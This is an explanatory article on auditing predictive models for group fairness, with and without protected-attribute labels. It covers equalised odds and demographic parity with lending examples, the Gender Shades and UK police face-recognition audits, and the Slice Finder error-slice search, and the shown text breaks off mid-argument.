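# Fairness audits with and without protected-attribute labels

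## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit examines a predictive model, or the decisions people make with its help, to find out whether it fails some groups of people more than others. Lenders, employers and hospitals use such models to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will have a stroke within two years. Most of these models are classifiers, which sort people into two classes. A classifier can be right nine times out of ten overall and still be wrong far more often about one group than about others, so overall accuracy is not enough to detect the difference.

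The law requires some audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Developers or outside researchers do many other audits voluntarily.

The groups in an audit usually come from discrimination law. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which the law or the auditor forbids unjustified differences between groups. Protected attributes vary by place. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* that caste matters in South Asia but is absent from American frameworks. They reviewed 73 fairness studies of healthcare AI and found that 66 defined groups by demographic variables, most often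 sex (49 studies) and race or ethnicity (47). Only 14 used a socioeconomic variable such as type of insurance.

An attribute-based audit uses each person's recorded protected attribute to compare a model's results between groups. In an attribute-agnostic audit, the auditor searches the data for the parts where errors or other measured problems concentrate, without specifying which attributes are protected.

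### Outcome labels and attribute labels

Researchers use "label" for two different things, and an auditor may lack either. An outcome label is the recorded true outcome that the model was meant to predict for a person, such as whether a loan applicant repaid or defaulted. An attribute label is the recorded value of a person's protected attribute, such as whether the applicant is a woman.

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, distinguish outcomes from attributes by calling them "target labels" and "group labels". Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses "true label" and "protected labels". Elsewhere the reader has to infer the meaning from context. The "unlabeled data" in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) lack outcomes, while *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially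 Reweighted Learning* (2020) covers the reverse case, where outcomes are known but groups are not. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, also uses "label" for the classifier's own output.

Any audit that counts errors needs outcome labels, whether or not it uses protected-attribute labels, because an error is a mismatch between a prediction and the true outcome. For example, Slice Finder, the attribute-agnostic search tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), takes a true outcome for every example as part of its input.

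### The basic rates, and a lending example

Y denotes the true outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the protected attribute. In lending, for example, Y = 1 could mean that the applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 that the lender approves the loan. The true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1), is the share of people with Y = 1 for whom the model predicts 1. The false positive rate, Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=0), is the same share among people with Y = 0. "Positive" only means the value 1. A positive prediction is good news for a loan applicant but bad news for a patient flagged for stroke, so an auditor has to work out which error hurts whom for each use of a model.

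Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned these rates into a criterion that they called equalised odds. It requires that

Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=y)

be the same for every group a, at y = 1 and again at y = 0. In words, the true positive rate must be equal across the groups, and so must the false positive rate. A weaker version, equal opportunity, drops the condition on false positives and asks only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

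Demographic parity is simpler. It requires the rate of positive predictions, Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=a), to be the same in every group, and it does not use Y.

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from each of two groups. (The letters in the table are just the groups' names; the A in the formulas is the attribute that divides them.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 100 who would repay | 90 | 70 |
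| Approved, of 100 who would default | 30 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Approved, of all 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| Correct decisions, of all 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |

The lender violates equalised odds because the two groups have the same false positive rate but different true positive rates. Tomar measures the size of a violation as the larger of the gaps in these two rates, which here is 20 percentage points. The violation harms creditworthy applicants in group B, because the lender rejects 30% of them but only 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A. The pooled figures show only that the lender decides 75% of cases correctly.

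The lender also fails demographic parity, but by less. It approves 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 83%. Hardt and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from the legal literature that treats a ratio of 80% or lower as a sign of discrimination. This lender passes that test even though wrongful refusals differ threefold between the groups.

The two criteria can also contradict each other. If the lender approves 50 of group B's defaulters instead of 30, both groups have an approval rate of 60% and demographic parity holds exactly. But group B's creditworthy applicants are no better off, and the extra loans go to people who cannot repay them. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Equalised odds can also hold while demographic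 parity fails. If only 50 of group B's 200 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, equalised odds holds exactly but the approval rates are 60% and 45%. Even a model that made no errors would fail demographic parity here, since it would approve 100 people in group A and 50 in group B.

That last fact is the main reason Hardt and colleagues give for preferring equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. But the criterion depends only on the prediction, the attribute and the outcome, and they prove that very different causal stories, which people might judge very differently, can produce identical data for all three. An equalised-odds audit therefore shows whether a gap exists and how wide it is, but doesn't identify its cause.

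The data an auditor needs depends on the fairness criterion. Equalised odds requires the model's decisions, the actual outcomes and the protected-attribute labels, whereas demographic parity requires only the decisions and the labels. New York City's hiring law requires an audit of the second kind. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must at least calculate selection or scoring rates, and the ratios between them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An employer can therefore comply without knowing whether the rejected candidates would have done the job well.

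### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lending table requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. No real lender knows this, because lenders can observe repayment only on loans they make. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects hiring in the same way.

In the example, the lender's books would show 90 repaid loans and 30 defaults in group A, and 70 repaid loans and 30 defaults in group B. They would not include the creditworthy people whom the lender refused, 10 in group A and 30 in group B. If the auditor computes the true positive rate from the books, it is 100% in both groups, because everyone in the books got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted applicants is always zero, whatever the gap in the whole population. *Characterizing Fairness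 Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports a test on consumer loan applications that used synthetic outcomes so that the truth was available for every applicant. Evaluating only the funded applicants understated the disparities.

An auditor can substitute predictions for the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants, but prediction errors can distort the audit. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for the simplest comparison, the difference between two groups in the share who would repay. Each group's estimated share is off by its refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error for its refused applicants. If a lender refuses half of group B and the predictions overstate repayment among those applicants by 10 percentage points, group B's estimate is 5 points too high. The comparison is then wrong unless group A's estimate is off by the same amount. This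 problem doesn't affect demographic parity, because the lender knows whom it approved. Equalised odds depends on repayment outcomes, so a lender with perfect attribute labels may still be unable to audit for it.

### Slices and subgroups

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share features or resemble one another. In a table of applicants, a short list of conditions defines a slice, such as residents of Germany aged 20 to 30. Photographs and scans have no columns to set conditions on, so the search for slices relies on similarity. *Domino* (2022) defines these slices as coherent, possibly overlapping subgroups, each capturing a concept that a domain expert would recognise. Neither definition mentions protected attributes. A slice may match a protected group, include members of several, or be unrelated to any.

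An intersectional subgroup consists of people who share the same values of two or more protected attributes, such as Black women. A single-attribute audit, also called a unitary or single-axis audit, examines each attribute separately. For example, it compares Black applicants with white applicants, then women with men. Souligne and Subbian (2026) write in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* that most evaluations of clinical models are single-attribute audits. A model can look acceptable on each attribute and still be unfair to an intersectional subgroup, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

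The formulas need no change for the finer groups. As *Classification* notes, an auditor can always merge several attributes into one whose values are the combinations, so that two sexes and five racial categories give ten groups, and equalised odds then applies to the ten. (The chapter adds that this bookkeeping does not capture what intersectionality means in social thought, the distinct disadvantage of belonging to several groups at once.)

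Souligne and Subbian compared subgroups defined by race, by gender and by both together in a model of stroke risk for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The gap in true positive rates was 0.018 between races, 0.032 between genders and 0.094 across the combined subgroups. Some widening is inevitable because the rate for all women is an average over Black women and white women, and averaging reduces differences. Souligne and Subbian also found that the disparities were about as large as random assignment to subgroups would produce. A wider intersectional gap is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it isn't enough on its own to establish a real disparity.

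### Three situations called "without labels"

A protected attribute can be left out of a model and still be available for an audit. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish "fairness under unawareness", where developers deliberately withhold the attribute from the model, from cases where the attribute is missing or inaccessible. For example, a lender whose model never uses race may still have race on file, which would let an auditor compare error rates by race.

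In a fairness audit, "without labels" can describe three different states of the data. Whether an auditor can manage without attribute labels depends on which one applies.

The attribute may be in the data as an ordinary column that nobody has named as protected. Sex may be one of fifteen columns in a file, next to occupation and education, and a search for high-error slices can return "sex = female" as readily as any other condition. The information is there, but people often do not know in advance which columns deserve attention. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three predictive tools at Stanford Health Care and identified eleven groups at risk of unfair results, most of them socioeconomic or clinical groups outside the usual demographic list. Where a hospital already records the relevant fact, an attribute-agnostic audit has a fair chance of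 finding such a group. Once somebody has named the column, an attribute-based audit can measure the gap directly.

Often, though, nobody has recorded the protected attribute. The usual reasons, according to *Proxy Fairness* (2018), are privacy, expense, or a failure to foresee the need when the data was collected. The recorded features may still help predict the attribute, as postal code partly predicts race in the United States. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings". A feature or prediction that stands in for the unrecorded attribute is a proxy.

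Many weak proxies can together predict a protected attribute well. Suppose two groups are the same size and a feature's average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess at a person's group from that feature alone is right only about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind, it is right about 84% of the time. *Classification* makes the same point with browsing histories, in which a visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a person's gender but a long list of visits reveals a good deal. An auditor who has proxies but no labels can estimate group differences or run a search that may find a set of people close to the protected group. The quality of either result depends on how well the features predict the attribute. The same is true when the attribute is only partly recorded, at least for the people who left the question blank.

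The hardest case is an attribute that is neither recorded nor predictable from the recorded features. A model that cannot tell two groups apart will approve them at the same rate, but it can still make more errors on one of them. For example, suppose a lender records only whether applicants have a long credit history, and approves those who do. Half of each group has one, so the feature does not help predict who belongs to which group. In the first group, 90% of people with a long history would repay, as would 10% of those without. Members of the second group share an illness that the lender does not record, and half of them would repay, with or without a long history. The lender approves 50% of each group, but decides correctly for 90% of the first and only 50% of the second.

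An auditor with complete outcome labels who searched this lender's data for slices would find only two, long history and short history. If the groups are of equal size, the lender is right about exactly 70% of the people in each slice, so error rates are equal across everything on record. The auditor could find the 40-point difference between the groups only by getting the attribute from somewhere else, for instance by asking a sample of the applicants.

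## The case for auditing with recorded protected attributes

The main argument for auditing with recorded protected attributes is that they offer the most direct way to measure a system's error rate for a particular group. If auditors suspect that a system fails Black women, for example, they can use the labels to calculate its error rate for the Black women in the test data. They can then compare that rate with another system's or with that of next year's version, and present it to a regulator who enforces a law about race and sex. Developers can also use the labels to correct the model's decisions.

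### The steps of an audit

A British test of police software is a good worked example because the testers published their method along with their results. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Cognitec's software compares a photograph of an unknown person with about 19 million custody images and returns possible matches, which officers review. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the software's accuracy for different groups.

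The auditor first chooses attributes and a metric. The laboratory chose gender, age and ethnicity, and compared Asian, Black and white people because these are the largest groups in the population and the arrest records. It measured how often a search returns the right person when that person is in the database (the true positive rate) and how often it returns anyone when the person is not in the database (the false positive rate). Both rates depend on the face-match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match.

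Next the auditor needs attribute labels. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people who had stated their own ethnicity and gender. They were recruited through the Police Cadets and agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody images. Since it decided who was in the database, it also knew the right answer to every search.

The auditor then computes the metric for each group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the general form. For each group a, the auditor takes the n_a people in the test data who belong to it and calculates the metric on them alone. If the metric is accuracy, the estimate is

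Z_a = (number of correct predictions in group a) / n_a.

The estimate is right on average, but its variance typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n_a, so a rate for a small group can be far off by chance. For this reason the auditor reports a confidence interval or a standard error with each rate. These are the police software's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8:

| | False positive rate | Standard error |
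|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for Black women is roughly 5% to 15%, and the one for Black men has an upper limit of about 1%. If the two true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The gap between Asian women and Asian men could easily be due to chance (p = 0.339).

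The standard error has to reflect the number of people as well as the number of photographs. The cohort included 60 Black women, and the laboratory ran about ten of these searches per person. Searches for the same woman tend to succeed or fail together, so an auditor who treated the roughly 600 searches as independent would get a standard error of about 1.2 points, less than half the published figure.

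The threshold matters just as much. At 0.85 the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found only 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. An auditor therefore learns little about fairness in use without testing the settings that the police use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds more than 99% of the people who are in the database, and is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

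### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Its results describe products on sale in April and May 2017, not current ones.

They first had to build a test set. They labelled two existing collections of faces by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colour.

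Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin labels. The authors used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology and grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a one-point error would rarely change a portrait's group. They chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the finished set.

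| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

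(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures only make sense as the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

Sampling error cannot explain gaps of this size. With about 270 darker-skinned women in the set, the 95% interval around Microsoft's 20.8% error rate runs from about 16% to 26%. Photograph quality was a more serious concern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. This makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that skin colour itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker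 skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

Researchers who work on auditing without attribute labels have relied on the same portraits. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) developed a method that improves a model's accuracy for groups without needing labels for them. The gender classifier they trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs was 98.4% accurate on that collection, but on the parliamentary portraits it misclassified 39.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The celebrity photographs had no race labels, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could report the disparity only because they had a data set with race and gender labels. Their method cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 12.5% without using the labels, but they also needed the labels to measure that improvement.

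### Comparing systems and years

Auditors can reuse a labelled test set. London's Metropolitan Police collected the photographs of the 401 people in 2022 to test a different company's software, and the National Physical Laboratory reused them to test Cognitec's. The laboratory then ran the same searches on the software intended to replace Cognitec's, as its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes. Over a range of thresholds, the new software made no errors, so no group had a higher error rate than another.

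The two products can also be usefully compared outside that range, but by error rate and not by threshold, because they score similarity on different scales. When the laboratory loosened the Idemia threshold until 5% of searches gave a false positive, the only significant differences were between age groups. Cognitec's software also had significant differences by gender and ethnicity, at an overall false positive rate of only 2.7%. However, at a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of the people it should find, the new software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The test photographs were also generally of good quality, and footage from a doorbell or a street camera may not allow a threshold with no errors.

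Cognitec has replied that the police were using an old version. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company says that later upgrades have "significantly minimized bias". The laboratory could check this claim by running the newer version on the same photographs.

The American standards agency NIST makes such comparisons continuously. Its *FRTE Demographics* lists face-recognition algorithms with the date each company submitted them. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of faces overall, then measures the false match rate for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that in 2019 NIST found false positive rates differing between groups by orders of magnitude. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric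 age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms for a related task, estimating age from a face.

Gender classifiers were still less reliable on women's faces in at least one recent test. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on AI-generated faces. Two correctly classified at least 98.5% of men's faces regardless of expression or attractiveness, while the third's accuracy on men's faces ranged from 72.5% to 98.8%. Accuracy on women's faces varied more, depending on race and the trait the image generator was told to depict. Because the faces were synthetic, the results can't show how much has changed since 2017.

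Comparisons between different test sets can mislead even when the faces are real. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin tone. Person-detection software did better on darker skin in this set but better on lighter skin in an older set called FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the conflict to differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the gap between skin tones was no longer significant among photographs that showed most of the body. A trend in a group's error rate is therefore convincing only if the auditor keeps the test set fixed or controls for such differences.

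### Named grounds in law

Discrimination law deals in named grounds. British public authorities must have "due regard" to equality when they carry out their work, under the Public Sector Equality Duty, and the Home Office says that the laboratory designed its test to identify effects on protected characteristics, "in particular race, age and gender". New York City's hiring law likewise requires figures by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the laboratory had reported only that false matches were concentrated in one cluster of similar photographs, the police could not have used the result to assess their duty until somebody worked out who was in the cluster. (The law can also restrict the collection of the labels.)

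In response to the British findings, police chiefs updated their equality assessments, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. Its summary also mentions the replacement software. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

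Labels also help auditors identify who is harmed. When a police search returns a wrong match, the person at risk is the one in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The laboratory had labels for both people. At a threshold of 0.7, if searches were spread evenly over the six groups of men and women, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong matches and white men 4%. If the searches followed the pattern of actual arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. An auditor with only the error rates would have misjudged which group was most often wrongly listed.

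### Correcting decisions group by group

An auditor who has found a gap may be able to close it without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equalised odds by changing only the final decisions. Their method requires the data already used in the audit and the group of each new person.

Take the lender from the earlier example, who approves 90% of the people who would repay in group A and 70% in group B, along with 30% of the people who would default in each. Suppose the lender has only the model's yes or no to work with. It leaves group B's decisions alone. In group A it approves a random 77% of the applicants whom the model accepts and a random 10% of those whom the model rejects. Group A's rates are then

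true positive rate = 0.9 × 0.767 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70
false positive rate = 0.3 × 0.767 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.30

which are the same as group B's. Equalised odds holds, though only because the lender now treats group A worse, a result that critics call levelling down.

The lender cannot raise group B to group A's position in the same way. To approve 90% of group B's repayers, it would have to accept a random two thirds of the group B applicants the model rejects, which would raise the group's false positive rate from 30% to 77%. The model does not separate group B's repayers from its defaulters well enough to do better, and randomly changing the model's decisions adds no information.

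Most lenders have a score, which gives them more options. They approve everyone above a threshold, and lowering it raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A graph of one rate against the other, over all possible thresholds, is called an ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues draw one for each group. A lender can put a group at any point on its curve by choosing a threshold. It can also reach any point on a straight line between two points on the curve by approving everyone above a higher threshold, refusing everyone below a lower one, and deciding the cases in between by a weighted coin toss. Further randomness can move a group below its curve, but no rule based on the score and the group label can move it above the highest points reachable with one or two thresholds.

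Under equalised odds, the lender has to choose one point on the graph that all the groups can reach. At any given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate they can share is the one attainable for the group for which the score works worst. The best shared curve is therefore the minimum of the groups' curves at each false positive rate, and the group that sets the minimum can change from one part of the graph to another. Equal opportunity is easier to meet because it ignores false positives. The lender can use one fixed threshold for each group and doesn't have to randomise any decisions.

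Hardt and colleagues regard the ceiling as a useful incentive. A lender that loses money under equalised odds can recover it by predicting better for the worst-served group, for instance by collecting more informative features. This shifts the cost of poor prediction from that group to the lender. They also prove that correcting a good score after training adds little loss compared with building fairness into the training. For a suitably scaled measure of loss, the corrected decisions have a loss at most 2√2 × d above the lowest possible under equalised odds. Here d is the largest difference between the distributions of the actual score and the ideal score among people with the same group and outcome.

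Labels can also lead to a fix that no longer needs them. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". They traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could train the model to handle changes in hairstyle, then use it without knowing anyone's gender.

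### Groups that nobody listed

Critics object that an attribute-based audit covers only the groups somebody thought to record. Gender Shades, an audit of face-analysis products, sorted everyone into male and female, as the products did. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 test by Scheuerman and colleagues in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two commercial systems recognised gender less accurately in people with Down syndrome than in a control group, by about 7% on one and 4% on the other, with a high error rate for men with the syndrome. Labels for sex and skin type would not have revealed either problem.

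Defenders reply that an auditor need not choose the groups before collecting the data, because a well-labelled set can be divided in many ways afterwards. The photographs that Xiang and colleagues collected fall into 1,234 groups, each a combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the largest gaps were between these combinations. The photographs are also labelled for hair, lighting, pose and much else. Using these labels, the researchers found that software that divides a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly. They say nobody had documented this problem before.

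This reply is strong when somebody has recorded the attribute and the groups are large enough to measure. But half of those 1,234 groups have nine images or fewer. The British police test set included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, and the laboratory published no separate rates for them. Xiang and colleagues also asked participants about disability but withheld the individual answers to protect privacy. An outside auditor therefore could not use the published labels to look for a gap like the one for people with Down syndrome.

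## The case for auditing by where errors concentrate

Supporters of attribute-agnostic audits argue that many of the people a model fails belong to groups that nobody has listed, so an auditor should start from the errors and see whom they affect. A search can find a cluster of errors among dialysis patients, or in photographs taken at night, before anyone suspects it. The auditor still needs outcome labels but doesn't have to decide beforehand which characteristics matter.

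Mahamadou and colleagues quote a software engineer who described this difficulty to an earlier group of researchers: "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?" The engineer answered that developers release the model and find out when somebody complains online.

### Groups missing from the lists

Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 healthcare studies. Only ten used a clinical variable, such as a second disease, and only four used a feature of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. None looked at disability, although discrimination law often protects it, or at patients with limited English. Mahamadou and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to audit whichever attributes existing data sets contain.

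Such lists can miss real failures. The review cites an evaluation of a breast-cancer screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The system performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but did worse on some subgroups defined by imaging and pathology, so an audit by demographic group alone would have passed it. A neglected clinical group can also overlap with a protected one. In breast-cancer prediction, fixing poor performance on patients with dense breasts reduced the disparities for Black patients.

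Algorithms also create their own groups of people. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* lists dog owners, sad teenagers, gamblers and single parents among the categories that companies and governments use to choose advertisements, set prices and fund services. Other groups are based on clicking behaviour or web traffic and have no everyday name, so nobody could have listed them in advance. However, discrimination law does not usually protect dog owners, so an auditor who finds that they get worse results still has to argue that the difference is wrong.

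Mahamadou and colleagues' three case studies at Stanford Health Care raised concerns that a standard list leaves out. The researchers asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers which people might be harmed by three tools, which they called LabAlert, HeartRead and SendOff. LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip the test. One clinician worried that it would discourage tests for patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, because their recent results could look misleadingly stable. HeartRead looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms. One of its developers pointed out that a trace suggesting disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young African-American athlete. SendOff predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients thought it might serve people badly if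 they could not read their discharge instructions in English.

These cases support the premise that standard lists are incomplete, but they don't show that an error search would find the missing groups. The researchers found the groups by asking people, and most of the answers were suspicions rather than measured errors. One developer did report that earlier versions of SendOff had performed worse for frail patients and for those with diabetes or mental illness. Mahamadou and colleagues conclude that purely data-driven methods would miss important disparities. An error search is unlikely to pick out athletes in a file of heart traces that has no column for sport.

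Interviews have a similar weakness, since people can name only the groups that come to mind. One clinician couldn't think of any way LabAlert might be unfair to racial minorities, but that is little evidence that it is fair to them. The two approaches work best together when the hospital uses the interviews to decide what to record. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend standard fields for interpreter use, preferred language and housing. Once those columns exist, a search can check them and their combinations without anyone guessing which will matter.

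### How Slice Finder searches a table

Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues built in 2018, searches a table of data for groups of people, called slices, where a model's errors concentrate. The auditor supplies a row for each person, with the recorded features, the true outcome and the model's prediction. Each slice is defined by conditions on the features. Chung and colleagues prefer slices with few conditions, because they are easier to understand, and large slices, because errors in them affect more people.

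The tool scores each prediction by its log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A confident correct prediction scores close to 0, a 50:50 guess scores 0.693, and a confident mistake scores much higher. For each slice S, Slice Finder compares the average loss with the average in S′, the rest of the data. The slice has to pass two tests. The first is Welch's t-test, which asks whether chance could explain the difference:

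t = (mean loss in S − mean loss in S′) / √(σ²_S / n_S + σ²_S′ / n_S′)

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses and n is the number of people. The second test is the effect size, which measures how large the difference is compared with the ordinary spread of losses:

φ = √2 × (mean loss in S − mean loss in S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

An effect size of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

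Both tests are necessary because, in a large data set, almost any difference is statistically significant. Chung and colleagues tried the tool on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The average loss was 0.41 for about 20,000 men and 0.22 for about 10,000 women. If losses vary equally in the two groups, t is about 23, which chance would almost never produce, but the effect size is only 0.28.

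The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of columns, so Slice Finder works from simple slices to complex ones:

1. It cuts numeric columns such as age into ranges and forms every slice that has a single condition.
2. It calculates the effect size of each slice. Slices that reach a threshold T, which the auditor sets, join a queue, and the tool puts the others aside.
3. It tests the queued slices for significance, starting with the largest. It reports those that pass and puts the others aside.
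4. It stops once it has reported as many slices as the auditor asked for. Otherwise it adds one more condition to each slice it has put aside, skips any result that only narrows a slice it has already reported, and returns to step 2.

This is a breadth-first search of a lattice, because the tool examines all slices with one condition before any with two, and each slice with two conditions is the overlap of two simpler ones.

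When a tool tests thousands of slices, some will look bad by chance. Slice Finder limits these false positives with a procedure called alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for the risk of false positives, draws on it for each test, and adds to it whenever a result is significant. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries, divided by the expected number of all discoveries, at or below a chosen level α. Unlike many standard corrections, alpha-investing doesn't require the auditor to know the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder uses its whole remaining budget on each test, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to have real problems. If they don't, little of the budget is left for later slices.

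These are the first five slices it reported from the census data:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, with a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

Marital status is a good example of what supporters hope such an audit will find. Anti-discrimination law protects it in many places, but only two of the 73 healthcare studies used it. Here it came first in a search that was not set up to look for it. It may also explain much of the gap between men and women, since the model does badly on both husbands and wives, and the file contains nearly nine times as many husbands. An auditor who compared only men and women would have seen the gap but missed this likely reason for it. The two capital-gain slices are less useful for fairness because each covers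 fewer than 100 people with the same odd entry in a tax column.

Slice Finder needs protected attributes as columns but does not distinguish them from other columns, so the auditor has to read the results and recognise that "married" is a legally sensitive category and "capital gain of $3,103" is not. The auditor still decides which attributes are protected, only later than in an attribute-based audit.

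Because of step 4, once the tool has reported women as a slice, it never examines Black women as a separate slice, however much worse the model performs for them. Chung and colleagues chose this rule to keep the list of results short, which makes sense for debugging, but in a fairness audit it can hide the group for which the model performs worst. The auditor can get around the rule by raising the threshold T until the larger slice no longer qualifies and the tool adds conditions to it, but this also discards milder problems elsewhere.

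Nobody knows the full list of bad slices in a real data set, so Chung and colleagues tested the search by planting some. They chose slices at random and flipped half the outcome labels in them. The lattice search recovered the planted slices more accurately than a decision tree, because a tree divides people into groups that cannot overlap. The search also did much better than ordinary clustering, which groups similar people without regard to errors. On the real data, the clusters had an average effect size of about zero.

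### Why an accuracy gap is not an equalised-odds gap

Chung and colleagues say that Slice Finder can also detect violations of equalised odds. They argue that if a model is less accurate for one slice than for everyone else, then its true positive rate or false positive rate must differ as well. This is wrong, because accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is. (Their argument treats the false positive rate as one minus the true positive rate, but the two rates describe different people.)

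Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. TPR is the true positive rate, and TNR, the true negative rate, is one minus the false positive rate. Then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

Two imaginary lenders show what can go wrong:

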